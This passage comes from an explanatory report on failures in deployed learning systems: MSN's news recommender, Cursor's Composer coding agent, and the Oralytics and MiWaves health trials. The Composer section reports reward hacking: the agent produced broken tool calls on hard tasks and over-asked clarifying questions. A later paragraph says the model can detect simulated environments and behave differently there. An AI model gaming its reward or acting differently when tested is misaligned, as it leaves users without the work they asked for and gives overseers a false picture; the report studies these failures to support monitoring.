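Even with correct records, a learner can perform poorly when readers' interests change suddenly. Agarwal and colleagues saw this happen at MSN when news broke, and the business rules at MSN and Complex also changed over time. They respond to such changes by training continuously and resetting the learning rate, daily in MSN's case. Performance can recover quickly after a reset. When they replayed a day of MSN data, a new policy overtook the editors' ordering after about 65,000 interactions, which a site with 1,000 requests a second would receive in about a minute.

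Rollback to a safe policy, such as the editors' ordering, is meant for changes that make the learner worse. The decision to roll back depends on comparing the learner's results with the safe policy's estimated results on the same visits. An alarm based only on falling clicks would also go off on a slow news day, when the safe policy would have done no better.

The alarm takes time to trigger, even on a busy site. Suppose a faulty update cuts the click rate from 5% to 4% and always picks a different headline from the safe policy, with ten headlines and 33% exploration as before. The gap reaches three standard errors after about 131,000 visits. A site with 1,000 requests a second gets that many in about two minutes, but it must also wait ten minutes for clicks, so it loses about 7,000 clicks before the alarm. Complex, with 35,000 events a day, would need nearly four days.

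Yesterday's model may be a poor choice of safe policy, because a day-old policy did much worse than a fresh one on MSN. The editors' ordering, by contrast, stays current because people keep revising it.

Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated the live comparison on replayed MSN data, with each estimate ready within about ten seconds of a completed interaction. They say the system makes automatic rollback possible, but give no example of a rollback that stopped a real failure. Several customers planned to install alerts based on these estimates but had not yet done so.

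### Two errors in Composer's rewards

Cursor's two published failures involved training data that left something out or scored it badly. Its coding agent, Composer, works by issuing tool calls, such as commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from training. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

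Suppose, for example, that success scores 1 and failure scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely. Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls, so nothing made those less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, broken calls became more common. On a task with an 80% chance of success, a real attempt scores 0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts more likely and broken calls less likely.

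Cursor fixed the fault by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. The Decision Service likewise records a reward of 0 for a visit without a click. If it discarded those visits, every headline would have a click rate of 100%.

The other failure involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. If a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, then asking a question scores better than any edit with less than a 50% chance of being good. Cursor Tab deliberately has a similar zero-reward option, because showing no suggestion lets the programmer keep typing. But a Composer user has asked for an edit and has to answer the question before getting one.

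Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never penalized the agent for asking more questions, however many it asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the rate. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the broken tool calls.

They call both cases reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. They argue that hacks are less likely to go unnoticed in live training than in simulated training, because real users want their work done, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. In both failures, the reward did not capture this. The falling edit rate was informative because Cursor tracked it separately from the total reward, which might have shown steady improvement.

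### Outages in Oralytics and MiWaves

A registered trial can't fix a fault as freely as Cursor did, because the algorithm is part of the treatment. The Oralytics team therefore decided in advance what the system would do when something broke. Every morning, it prepared a schedule of prompts for each person covering the next 70 days. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* explains that the first day used the person's current data and the next two weeks a modified set of features. After that, the schedule included each prompt with probability 0.5. The team specified three fallbacks:

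1. If the app could not get a new schedule, it used the last one saved on the phone.
2. If the system could not build a schedule in the normal way, it chose each prompt with probability 0.5.
3. If data were missing or malformed, it stored the record but left it out of the next update.

The trial used all three. The table follows the incident list that Trella and colleagues published, except that it gives the correct year for some late-2023 dates that the original lists as 2024.

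| Date | Fault | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Could not read the learner's database | 1 | Probability 0.5 |
| November 16–17, 2023 | Learner's service down | 23 | Saved schedule |
| November 17, 2023 | Could not read the learner's database | 1 | Probability 0.5 |
| November 25–30, 2023 | App-use data unavailable | 1 | Left out of update |
| December 15–16, 2023 | App-use data unavailable | 1 | Left out of update |
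| January 24–25, 2024 | Learner's service down | 24 | Saved schedule |
| February 21, 2024 | Could not read the learner's database | 5 | Probability 0.5 |

The two outages probably did little harm. The learner updated its policy only on Sundays, and both outages fell between Sundays. If a person's app had fetched the latest schedule, its prompts came from the current policy, though based on context a day or two old. The system had also drawn each prompt with a known probability, so researchers could still use the data.

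*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives the causes of some of these faults. App data were missing in two cases. In one, enrollment had grown until the learner sent more requests than the central controller would answer, so the team made the requests more efficient. In the other, the data were malformed. The database failed three times, and the team restarted it each time but had not found the cause when the paper appeared.

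Together, the incidents in the table affected about 218 decisions, or 2% of the trial's 11,060. Because of an engineering error not listed in the table, the system also saved seven participants' data incorrectly, which made 980 decisions, or 9% of the total, unusable for analysis. The fallbacks kept prompts going out, but they could not recover data that had been saved incorrectly.

Another fault was in the controller, which did not wait long enough to collect everyone's schedule and sent some people blank ones. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled, and the team fixed the fault on the next business day. The learner was working, so an automatic check on it alone would not have detected the problem.

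MiWaves ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants. Its checks were more detailed, partly because its team had learned from Oralytics. If the MiWaves learner could not make a decision, the controller sent a prompt with probability 0.5. If an update failed, the learner kept its previous policy. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes both systems.

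Several of its faults began outside the learning algorithm:

- On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but nobody told the learner. Its list of people no longer matched the real one, and one participant could receive the decision meant for another. The team corrected this within a day.
- The learner and the controller shared a computer and twice ran short of memory, which crashed the learner. The team added memory and an automatic warning, which later went off once. Ghosh and colleagues recommend giving each program its own reserved share of memory and processing power.
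- If a participant crossed a time zone and missed a check-in, the controller could skip a scheduled task. The learner then had the wrong time of day for that person at every later decision. The team repaired the time of day within two business days. It left the skipped tasks alone, since they affected fewer than 3% of decisions, and excluded those decisions from the updates.

The Oralytics and MiWaves teams gave top priority to faults that could harm participants or ruin the data, including too many or too few prompts and probabilities outside the allowed range. Oralytics staff checked for these by hand, while MiWaves used automatic email alerts. Neither team detected either of these two faults.

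### Tests before each release

Before releasing each version of Composer, Cursor runs benchmarks that include CursorBench, which its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a test of real-world software engineering. Such a check can catch a sudden loss of ability, but it may miss a slow decline if it compares each version only with the one before. If every update reduced the edit rate by 1%, no single drop would look alarming, but at one update every five hours the rate would fall 29% in a week. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the trend.

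An agent may also behave differently in a test than in production. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that it is running in a simulated environment, and that it then behaves differently.

Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, published by Spotify, analyses when a team can rely on such tests and skip the A/B test. Schultzberg's underlying paper, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), argues that a test's agreement with human judges is not enough. Past changes that raised the test score must also have improved the live result, and the next change must be of the same kind.

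The paper's example is a support chatbot with 200 past changes, each measured both offline and in an A/B test. The offline score explains 60% of the variation in true live effects, but noise in both measurements reduces the apparent figure to 24%. A team that ignored the noise might discard a useful offline test. After correcting for it, Schultzberg derives a rule that keeps the risk of releasing a change that is harmful or has no benefit at or below 10%. The team releases a change if its offline score rises by at least 2.94 points and drops it if the score falls by at least 3.02 points. About 20% of changes meet one of these conditions, and the rest still need an A/B test.

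Offline tests depend on an unbiased grader, and many use a language model to judge the answers. Suppose a new version gives a good answer 65% of the time, two percentage points more often than the old one. If the judge is three points less likely to mark the new version's good answers as good, the test could show a 0.25-point decline. A larger test would reduce the random error in that result but not the bias.

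Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline changes from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in click effects, and the rule required a rise of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent every change to an A/B test. Ratings designed to predict clicks rather than measure clarity might have done better.

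Once a team releases changes without A/B tests, it stops collecting the data that could show the rule is out of date. A greedy learner likewise gets no new data on a headline it has stopped showing. Schultzberg recommends a remedy similar to exploration, in which the team still sends a random share of the changes that pass the rule to an A/B test.

Cursor's check is narrower because it only looks for declines. Jackson and colleagues do not report how well changes in benchmark scores predict changes in users' responses. Cursor produces enough versions to measure this, since 200 updates take about six weeks, but it would need to run a separate A/B test for each one.

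Karampatziakis and colleagues suggest a slower start, with an A/B test of a fixed learned policy followed by another of the system as it updates itself. The updating version should train only on its own share of traffic, since it will have only its own data after release. Outbrain enforces this by labelling every action and reward with the version that produced it. Abensur and colleagues also check whether a learner makes similar choices in similar contexts, and whether its choices in the same context change much within an hour. Large hourly changes are normal in a new learner, but in an old one they may indicate a fault or a change in the news.

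### Faults that nobody recorded

These accounts describe only failures that someone noticed, understood and was willing to publish. The writers also built the systems they describe, so they had some reason to choose failures that were successfully repaired.

The accounts also contain little information about how often failures happen. Cursor describes two reward failures but not how many versions it released in the same period, which could be 144 in a month at one every five hours. Incident counts from Oralytics and MiWaves aren't comparable, because a system with more detailed checks will record more faults even if it is equally reliable. The lack of any case of too many prompts is reassuring but weak evidence, because if each trial had a 50% chance of such a fault, two trials would both avoid it one time in four.

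Some faults look like ordinary disappointing results. If a bug made a health app's learning algorithm choose at random, the trial would show no benefit from learning, and the team might conclude that people's responses were too similar or too noisy to learn from. Ghosh and colleagues warn that crashes like those in MiWaves can easily go unnoticed without a monitoring system and can change the data.

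An operator can estimate how many faults its monitoring misses by deliberately adding faults, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the MSN log, and counting how many set off an alarm. Ghosh and colleagues include such stress tests among the ways to check a deployed system. These tests can measure detection only for faults that somebody has thought of, and probably nobody had anticipated the blank identifier in Microsoft's chatbot.
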